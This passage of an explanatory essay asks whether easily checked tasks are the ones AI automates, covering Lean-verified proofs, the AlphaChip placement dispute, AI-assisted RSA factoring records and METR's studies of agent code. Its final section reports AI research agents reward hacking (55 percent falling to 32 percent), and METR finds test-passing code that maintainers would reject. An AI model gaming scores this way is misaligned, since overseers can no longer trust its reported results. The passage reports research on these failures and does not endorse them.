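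A separate complaint is that OpenAI answered the wrong question. Hales describes the result as a breakdown "with forcing", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is presumably that the official wording allows such a force, although many mathematicians care more about a fluid without one. Even a perfect translation into Lean would not settle whether OpenAI solved the right problem.

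### Proof as a social process

In 1979, long before AI could prove anything difficult, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised the underlying objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Some computer scientists then hoped to make software reliable by proving programs correct. The three replied that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. They thought a long mechanical proof about a program would never go through this process, because nobody would want to read it.

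DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to AI, describing OpenAI's October release as industrial pollution. Producing a proof now takes almost no effort, but understanding one still takes an expert's time, so every release uses up attention that mathematicians could have given to other things. In their view, an unreadable proof does not function as a proof, because the reader gets only a yes or a no from it.

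They also think the search for a proof improves the definitions. In 1750 Leonhard Euler claimed that a solid with flat faces and *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces has *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they had a rigorous definition of the solids Euler meant. A machine that only proved a formal version of the claim would have skipped that debate or relied on its outcome.

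The 1979 argument has not held up well as an account of how mathematicians know that a theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton still predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but Lean had accepted a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by September 2026 and accepted one of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Human reading has also been less reliable than the argument requires. Fukui recalls that mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but two colleagues needed more than 1,200 pages to close a remaining gap in 2004. The referees of the Kepler proof could say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct.

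The argument that a machine-checked proof leaves something out is stronger when it concerns understanding. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself by studying them. The mathematician David Bessis goes further and doubts that theorems are the main product of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem and appeared in a 700-page book by others. A checker that scores only finished proofs would not measure how useful the definitions were.

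A machine can also prove any number of true statements that nobody cares about. Until recently, mathematicians could judge a result partly by how hard it had been to prove. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks that this no longer works, and that mathematicians must now decide openly which questions are worth asking. Outsiders may accuse them of unfairly changing their standards, but he considers this part of their job. He compares them to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for cutting the price of gold soon after somebody discovered how to make it.

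### Understanding after the proof

Experts' available time limits how quickly people can examine formal statements. Suppose the specialists in one field can spare 200 hours a month and each statement takes 20 hours. They can examine ten a month, whether AI systems produce ten or ten thousand. Kallel and El Louadi expect the number of experts to stay roughly fixed for some years, though they concede that more mathematicians are learning Lean. Better libraries would also reduce the time per statement.

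Understanding a proof takes longer than checking what it proves. DeMillo and Lipton cite a warning by the mathematician Terence Tao that machine solutions that nobody has yet understood may discourage people from looking for other, more instructive approaches.

Understanding can still follow quickly when a result attracts enough interest. In May 2026, on the same day OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, five mathematicians posted a short version of the proof that they had checked themselves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out only as Lean code, is much harder to understand. Within five days, volunteers had cut the code to about 113,000 lines, roughly 1/150 of its original length. A 265-page guide reduces the central step to 13 assumptions but doesn't prove them. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration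 to produce a readable proof.

Fukui, a psychiatrist, calls the remaining work an "understanding debt". People need to understand why a method works before they can apply it to other problems, though they can now start from a theorem they know to be true. Fukui also found Lean useful when a proof failed. He had written a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Translating it into Lean forced him to state, as a separate assumption, a claim he had passed over without proof. Anyone who wants to continue can start from that claim instead of reading all 60 pages.

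Few mathematicians have a career reason to clarify and explain proofs that a machine has checked. Bessis jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no points, explaining other people's work loses them, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

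## How far do measurable scores carry AI in chip design?

A proof assistant can check definitively whether a finished proof is valid. Chip engineers have equally definite checks for some questions, such as whether a factory can make a given layout. But customers pay mainly for speed and low power use, which engineers can only estimate roughly early in the design or calculate slowly late in it. The best-known argument about AI in chip design is over how much it helps to have a machine optimize designs for the rough estimates.

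### From code to layout

Engineers describe a digital chip in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code but specifies a circuit. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the remaining work into five stages. Logic synthesis turns the code into a *netlist*, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. Floorplanning lays out the chip's main areas, and placement gives each component a position. Clock tree synthesis adds the network that keeps the components synchronized, and routing draws the wires.

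| Question | How engineers answer it | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the netlist do the same thing as the code? | A program looks for a proof that the two agree on every input (*logical equivalence*) | Exact |
| Can the factory make this layout? | A program compares every shape and gap with the factory's *design rules* | Exact |
| Will signals arrive on time, and how much power will the chip use? | Commercial software completes the layout and simulates or calculates the result | Good, but slow |
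| Does an early placement look promising? | A short program estimates wire length and crowding | Fast, but only a proxy |

A vast number of layouts can pass both exact checks, and the designer wants one of the best. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial software takes many hours, sometimes over a day, to evaluate a single design, while reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations would take one computer 114 years. A learning system therefore has to train on the fast proxies.

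### A score for macro placement

Most components on a chip are *standard cells*, tiny logic gates that can number in the millions. *Macros* are much larger ready-made blocks, such as memories, and a section of a chip may have a few hundred. *Macro placement*, choosing where the macros go, matters because everything else has to fit around them.

Designers first estimate how much wire a placement will need. For each group of pins that must connect, they draw the smallest rectangle around the pins and take half its perimeter:

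$$\text{HPWL}=(\max x-\min x)+(\max y-\min y).$$

Half-perimeter wire length (HPWL) estimates the wire needed to connect a set of pins by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around them. If the pins are at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. With three pins, this is the shortest possible length, because horizontal and vertical wires from all three can meet at (1,1), using 2, 2 and 3 units. With more pins, the minimum can be longer than the estimate, and real wires also take detours around obstacles.

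Short wires alone do not make a good layout, since packing everything into one corner would leave no room to route them. Google's method therefore adds two penalties. Its *proxy cost* is

$$W+0.5\,D+0.5\,C,$$

where *W* is the total estimated wire length, scaled to a small number, *D* measures how densely components fill the chip, and *C* measures how congested the wiring will be. Lower is better. For one layout in Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), the three terms were 0.102, 0.518 and 0.973, which gives a cost of about 0.85. Density and congestion account for almost nine-tenths of that. No term measures whether signals arrive on time.

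### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini and colleagues, then at Google, trained a neural network to place macros at low proxy cost. They published the method in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), and in 2024 Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* gave it the name AlphaChip. The 2020 version works as follows:

1. The program divides the chip into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
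2. It takes the macros one at a time, largest first. For each macro, the network reads the netlist and the positions chosen so far, then gives every grid square a probability.
3. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and puts the macro on one of the others.
4. After the last macro, it arranges the clusters of standard cells as if springs joined the connected ones, with an extra force to push overlapping ones apart.
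5. It calculates the proxy cost and gives the network the negative of that cost as its reward. Earlier steps earn nothing.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to low-cost layouts more likely, and the program starts again with an empty chip.

When training ends, commercial software places the standard cells around the macros. The 2020 version enforced density only as a limit in step 3, and later versions added it to the objective function.

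Older placement programs start from scratch on every chip. AlphaChip's network can first train on other chips (pre-training) and then spend a few hours on the new one. In one of the researchers' experiments, a network without pre-training produced worse layouts after 24 hours than a pre-trained one did after 12.

The researchers tested the method on five blocks, or sections, of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, after pre-training it on 20 others. The method took three to six hours per block, while a human team had refined its layouts over several weeks. The *Nature* paper reported that the method's layouts were "superior or comparable" to the team's on all the main measures. RePlAce, a leading academic program, was faster, but three of its five layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too congested.

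The third rival was *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s. It starts with any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}.$$

The "temperature" *T* falls during the search. If *T* starts at 0.005, the program at first accepts 37 percent of changes that worsen the score by 0.005, and by the end it accepts almost none. Annealing is hill-climbing that sometimes accepts a worse layout, which helps the search escape from layouts that no single change would improve. In Google's tests, annealing's layouts had 14.4 percent more estimated wire and 24.1 percent more congestion than AlphaChip's.

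### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders could not repeat these tests because Google kept its TPU blocks private. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, instead ran Google's released code on public designs, rebuilding some missing parts. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) covers three open processor designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool) and a set of older IBM circuits. Simulated annealing and a commercial program from Cadence both did better than Google's method.

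A second group inside Google had already reached a similar conclusion about annealing, using 20 private TPU blocks and the IBM circuits. Google did not approve the group's paper for publication. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined the two studies in a critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024).

Markov's main technical objections are to AlphaChip's method. It places macros one by one and can't move them afterward, while annealing can move any macro at any time. Its coarse grid also forces small macros apart. On one IBM circuit, the reinforcement-learning layout needed 60 percent more wire than RePlAce's. Markov adds that the *Nature* paper claimed better timing although its score contained no timing term, left pre-training out of its stated running times, and gave results for too few blocks to rule out luck.

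Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the San Diego group did not run their method as the *Nature* paper describes it. They say the group skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The group also used 26 parallel programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early on at least four designs, and used older chip technologies of 45 and 12 nanometres, whereas Google's chips were below 7. They point out that Markov was a co-author of the unpublished Google paper and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

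Markov also repeated allegations of research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the paper and had it reviewed again. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor then told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal published an addendum by Goldie and colleagues, and Google released a network that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Markov was not satisfied, because Google had not released the training data and nobody outside the company could rule out that the network had been trained on circuits later used to test it.

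The objection about pre-training was serious because the 2023 study had left out the feature that was supposed to make AlphaChip better. So Cheng and colleagues ran new tests, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the results in December 2025. They used Google's pre-trained network, trained for twice the recommended number of rounds, raised the number of collecting programs to 256, and added 7-nanometre designs. On the one design that Google has made public, they got a lower proxy cost from AlphaChip than Google had reported, which suggests they were running the code correctly.

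Annealing still did better than AlphaChip on most measures. The tests covered nine cases, with three designs each laid out in three technologies. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six cases and used less wire in seven, though AlphaChip had better total timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six larger cases. The Cadence program had the shortest wires of any method in eight of the nine cases. On one BlackParrot design, it took 20 minutes, while AlphaChip took 64 hours on far more hardware.

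Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. Goldie and colleagues say that on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6. Cheng and colleagues found that pre-trained and untrained networks took about equally long on three versions of Ariane. Pre-training did help on an enlarged version with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed completely. Even there, annealing got a slightly better score in 10 hours than AlphaChip did in 189.

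### Why private chips kept the question open

Google's best evidence comes from a blind study in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements rather than by the proxy, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also had the best layout more often than the human experts did. But Google's blocks remain secret, and its software licences forbid it to publish comparisons with the commercial programs. CASP's organisers, by contrast, score predictions against structures that anyone can later examine.

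Google also used 10 of these layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. The layouts were probably good, since Google was unlikely to harm a multi-billion-dollar chip programme to defend a research paper. But their use does not show that annealing would have done worse on the same computers.

The critics' evidence also had gaps. The factory data for their 12-nanometre designs is proprietary, and Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 45-nanometre results and never received them. The 7-nanometre tests use an academic model of the technology instead of a real factory's. Google's one public design lacks the timing data needed to finish the chip, so Cheng and colleagues could compare only estimated wire length and proxy cost on it.

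The usual remedy is a shared benchmark. Patrick Madden helped standardise placement tests in 2001. He told Communications of the ACM that everybody in the industry has a "secret sauce", and that public benchmarks let companies compare results without revealing it. The magazine later asked Google for AlphaChip's results on such benchmarks and did not get them. Goldie and colleagues answer that they have published results on public designs, and that no open benchmark represents the newest technology.

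As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had reproduced the *Nature* claims. The critics now have the better case on public designs, because the new study met most of Google's objections and reached the same conclusion. AlphaChip may still have been the best method for Google's own chips in 2020, but outsiders cannot test that. It is also unclear whether other reinforcement-learning methods do better. Cheng and colleagues list 11 papers on such methods since 2021, but all of them report results only on contest designs with older technology and give no measurements of the finished layouts. The title of a more recent paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), implies that reinforcement learning has not yet reached expert quality.

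### Does a better score give a better chip?

Of the methods in the dispute, AlphaChip and annealing minimise the proxy cost, while human experts and the Cadence program do not use it. Cheng and colleagues' results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres show how much this difference can matter. In the table, "total lateness" is the sum of how late signals are wherever they miss their deadline.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (watts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
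|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 1,487 |
| Cadence program | 1.02 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 | 4.47 | 322 |

The layout with the best proxy cost had the worst timing, and the one with the worst proxy cost had the best timing. The human layout scored worse on density and congestion, but the software routed it without breaking any design rules, so the penalties indicated a problem that did not occur. The reversal is less clear-cut on the other designs.

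Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 layouts with low proxy costs, all produced for a single design by AlphaChip without pre-training. Of any two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost would have less wire about 70 percent of the time and use less power about 66 percent of the time. Its worst timing failure would be smaller about 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. In another test, they trained the network nine times on the same design. The proxy cost stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, but total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

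Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this analysis because it excluded layouts with a high proxy cost. The objection is reasonable, since any correlation looks weaker within a narrow range. Proxy cost may separate terrible layouts from decent ones quite well. But in its last hours, a search is choosing among decent layouts, and for those the proxy cost barely predicts timing.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap with other methods. They tested six placement methods, though not AlphaChip, on the 20 circuits in their benchmark, ChiPBench. They took each placement through all the later design stages with OpenROAD, a free set of design tools. The table shows average macro-placement results relative to OpenROAD's own placer, which scores 1.00 on every measure. Lower is better.

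| Method | Estimated macro wire | Final wire | Power | Area | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

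WireMask-EA cut the estimated wire length between macros by 35 percent, but the finished chips had 10 percent more wire. MaskPlace had by far the worst estimate but the best timing. This is partly because researchers often calculate the estimate, called half-perimeter length, from the macros alone, before placing the standard cells. Once all the cells are in place, half-perimeter length predicts the final wire length very well.

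Even a correct prediction of wire length is a poor guide to timing. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, so shortening a thousand unimportant wires does not help if one critical wire gets longer. On one version of Ariane, AutoDMP used 17 percent less wire than OpenROAD's placer, but its worst signal was about twice as late. The software had also added fewer *buffers*, small amplifiers that speed up long connections. Using fewer buffers saved area and power but made the chip slower.

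Some of the gap may come from the test itself. OpenROAD's placer can leave a minimum space between macros, while the research programs often pack them too closely for the later OpenROAD stages to handle well. Still, the results fit Goodhart's law, and some researchers are now changing the objectives used for placement. *PPAPlace* (2026), for instance, proposes objectives that account for more than one stage of the design.

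### Rewriting circuits with an exact check

A search can include bolder changes when an exact check ensures that the design still works. AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary system that also improved matrix multiplication, searched for ways to rewrite the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU to reduce area and power without changing what the circuit does. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

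Rewriting the circuit "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*)" as "*a* and (*b* or *c*)" reduces it from three gates to two, and trying all eight combinations of inputs shows that the two versions always agree. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to try. For these, an equivalence checker joins the outputs of the old and new circuits and searches for a logical proof that no input can make them differ. If it finds one, nobody has to trust the program that suggested the rewrite. On very complicated circuits, the checker may run out of time before it finds an answer.

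An exact check made AlphaEvolve's rewrite safe to accept but could not ensure that it was valuable, and the gain was modest. Google's ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the main benefit was getting it earlier, in code that engineers can read.

Equivalence checking also needs a correct circuit to compare with. An engineer who asks a language model for a new circuit has only a description in English. Benchmarks for hardware code therefore include a reference solution. VerilogEval, an early benchmark, simulates the model's circuit and compares its outputs with the reference's. As with software tests, a circuit can pass and still fail on an untested input, and a manufacturer can't easily correct a mistake in a finished chip.

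Newer benchmarks are closer to engineers' daily work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites HWE-Bench, which asks agents to repair real hardware bugs, and FIXME, which tests how well models verify designs. It also cites Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, a set of 783 tasks that Nvidia researchers released in 2025. No model they tested wrote correct code on the first attempt for more than 34 percent of the code-writing tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is only a starting point.

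Researchers and companies are now building on these checks. *EvolVE* (2026) uses evolutionary search to write and improve Verilog. Cadence announced an agent for chip design and verification in February 2026, and Siemens has added agents to its verification software. If an agent misreads the specification, the circuit and the tests it writes can contain the same error, so engineers still need a reference design or tests from another source.

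## How well does ease of checking predict what AI can automate?

Wei's law fails if AI can't do a task that is easy to check, or can do one that is hard to check. The law is difficult to refute, though, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". An unsolved problem counts against it only if someone knows that a feasible solution exists. Wei also predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties within a few years, which is easier to test. He wrote this in 2025, so he may still be right about problems that are open today.

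### Factoring large numbers

In a blog post on the limits of verifiability, Alperen Keles offers prime factorization, finding the primes that multiply to a given number, as a counterexample to the idea that problems with easily checked answers are easy to automate. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but finding one can be extremely hard. The widely used encryption system RSA depends on this difficulty, because anyone who splits a public key into its two primes can read the messages it protects.

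Keles argues that factoring is hard to learn because it gives no partial credit. One chess game or computer program can be better than another, and a learner can work out which choices made the difference, but all wrong factors are equally wrong. Someone who divides a 600-digit number by a million candidate primes without success has learned almost nothing about which prime to try next. Factoring therefore has all of Wei's properties except graded reward. Wei's remedy, averaging over many examples, helps only if the system can already factor some of the numbers.

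Keles goes too far, however, when he says that nobody has found a pattern that does essentially better than brute force. The best methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For the target 1,649, the steps are:

1. 41² is 1,681, which leaves a remainder of 32.
2. 43² is 1,849, which leaves a remainder of 200.
3. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
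4. So (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80². Since 41 × 43 = 1,763 leaves a remainder of 114, the difference 114² − 80² is a multiple of 1,649.
5. That difference equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The results of steps 1 and 2 are called *relations*. A program can check each relation immediately. One relation doesn't reveal a factor, but a large enough collection almost always leads to one. Mathematicians can therefore measure partial progress on a problem that seemed to offer no way to do so.

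The *general number field sieve*, the fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, is an elaborate version of this idea. To factor a number *N*, it needs roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

steps. For a key of 2,048 bits (binary digits), this comes to about 2¹¹⁷. Trying every possible factor could take about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions.

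### The factoring records of 2026

In 2020 a team used the sieve to factor RSA-250, a 250-digit number from an old prize contest. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). A member of the team said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing.

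Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, summarises his account. Lu used the same sieve and open-source program as the 2020 team, but moved the heaviest calculations to graphics processors (GPUs) with the help of Cognition's coding agents. The program collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. The whole calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth around $414,000. Lu estimates that collecting relations cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best publicly known methods before then.

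Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a larger number with Claude. His page, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), lists the two 135-digit primes, so a reader can quickly check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis also used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

The agents set both records by making an existing program faster, without a new factoring algorithm. Progress on that task can be measured in small steps, because an engineer can time each version on a small number and confirm that the relations it finds are correct. The records therefore fit Wei's law as engineering successes, but they are not evidence against Keles's objection about factoring itself.

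Breaking the keys in common use would require a better method, not just faster software. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as Weis's number, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Another tenfold saving would still leave roughly 100 billion GPU-years of work.

AI has begun to contribute to methods as well. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor old 1,024-bit keys. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that a number *N* can be factored without random choices in a number of steps that, for large enough *N*, is below any fixed root of *N*. The previous guarantee was about the fifth root. The advance is theoretical, because the number field sieve already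 seems to be that fast in practice, though nobody has proved it.

Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key remains out of reach, even though a proposed answer is easy to check. In late November, a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had found a much faster way to factor numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). The article quotes a cryptographer who considers a forthcoming Anthropic paper very significant but no threat to RSA. *Is RSA broken?* reports that, by 1 December, nobody had broken a key of that size and a panel of cryptographers had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, which does not depend on factoring.

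### P versus NP

A general version of this question in computer science is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P equals NP, a fast method exists for solving every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and Wei's law would be close to a theorem. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some kinds of problem with quickly checkable solutions have no method that is fast on every example.

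This would not refute Wei's law, because a task that is hard in general can be easy at the sizes people care about. No known method for solving Sudokus stays fast as the grid grows, but a computer can solve the 9 × 9 puzzle in a newspaper almost instantly.

Researchers can also be wrong about what is hard. Rousseau's proof uses a technique that AI laboratories had published less than a day earlier, when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Many computer scientists had relied on it to judge which problems have no fast solution. Anyone who had used it to decide which problems Wei's law covers would have excluded too many.

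The P versus NP problem has an exact check, since Lean could verify a proof. Eisele noted on 5 December 2026 that it was still open, although AI had settled the related question about VP and VNP two weeks earlier. Aaronson wrote in November that he now felt a proof was not far off, but Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, does not expect to see one in his lifetime. Even learned estimates of progress like AlphaProof's might be little help on a problem where nobody knows a promising route.

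### Progress without an exact checker

The opposite test is whether AI improves at tasks that no program can mark exactly. Toner warns in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* against confusing such tasks with those that have no definite answer. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but a chemist must run an experiment to find out. Many different poems can meet the same set of formal constraints, and a reader can easily check whether a given poem does.

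Human preferences were the first widely used substitute for an exact check. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI describes training a model called InstructGPT on people's rankings of its answers, which no program could have marked right or wrong. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

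Human judgement is expensive, especially when a task needs an expert. Toner describes using one language model to mark another's work instead. A model judge can assess almost anything, but its marks aren't guaranteed to reflect what matters, so developers have to test it on each kind of task.

Two studies from 2025 made such judgements more reliable by breaking them into parts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns each instruction into a list of requirements. A model judge marks each item, with help from small programs where the requirement is exact, and the combined marks become the reward. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, this way raised its score by 4 points on one instruction-following test and 6 on another, and its win rate on a test of harder conversations by 3 points. These gains are modest,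 and they may partly reflect the model learning to produce answers that model judges score highly, since language models also did much of the marking on the tests.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of marking criteria to train models in medicine and science. On a medical benchmark, this method did up to about 30 percent better than training on a single overall mark from a model judge. A rubric makes a fuzzy task somewhat crisper, because judges are more likely to agree on whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects than on whether it deserves seven out of ten.

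Some progress is therefore possible without an exact checker. Whether this counts against Wei's law depends on how broadly we define "verifiable". If any judge who does better than chance counts as a verifier, the law covers nearly every task, and successes in fields without exact checkers cannot refute it.

Skills learned on tasks that can be marked automatically may also carry over to other tasks. For example, Toner says models learn from mathematics and code to notice a mistake, go back and try again, which is useful almost anywhere. In 2025 she guessed that only a small proportion of the tasks people want AI to do would be marked automatically, but that models could learn many of the others from a few hundred or thousand carefully chosen examples.

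### From passing tests to useful software

Programming has fast, automatic tests, and AI has improved at it very quickly. But people who maintain software want more from code than passing tests. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of its work was ready to use without changes. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

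In a later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review AI agents' solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, so the benchmark score was about twice the share of work they would have accepted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

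The gains shrink again between writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not keep pace either. Tests make writing code the easiest part of the job to automate, but somebody must also decide what to build, review the changes and find users, and faster coding does little to speed up these steps.

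The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures finished work more directly. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 a little over a year later, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

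This is fast progress on work that no program can mark exactly, and it is the strongest evidence here that an exact checker is not essential. But the best agent still fell short on nearly three projects in five. The results also don't show how the models improved. They may have practised on similar projects with model judges, or carried over skills from programming.

### Automating AI research

AI research allows a closer comparison because some of its tasks are easy to score and others are not. A program can measure a model's error on a fixed dataset within minutes, but an expert needs much longer to decide whether a study has answered an interesting question.

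Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, worked entirely with tasks of the first kind. Their company, Weco AI, sells a research agent. They built a system called AIDE² with two cycles, one inside the other:

1. In the inner cycle, a research agent repeatedly edits the code for a task, such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle, and sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution.
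2. The system marks that solution on hidden data. The average over all the tasks is the agent's grade.
3. In the outer cycle, a second agent reads the grades and rewrites the first agent's program. This changes how the first agent searches and what it remembers, but leaves the language model inside it untouched.
4. The system keeps the rewrite only if it earns a higher grade than the best version so far. Every version has the same budget, so it can't win by spending more.

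The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which people spent two years developing, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

The system chose these rewrites for their grades, so some may have been lucky or suited only to those tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four held-out benchmarks covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the commercial one on all four. The weather forecasting result is especially informative because the original tasks included nothing like it. But a version from halfway through the run beat the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, so a higher grade on the original tasks did not always mean better performance on other tasks.

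Rewarding high grades might also have encouraged cheating. To find out, the researchers asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then inserted the results into real training programs to see whether the gains survived. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the commercial agent. With only 38 cases, the gap between the final and commercial agents is just three cases, but the fall from 55 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Hidden marking may have helped, since exploiting the public score would not have improved an agent's result on the hidden test that decided which version survived.

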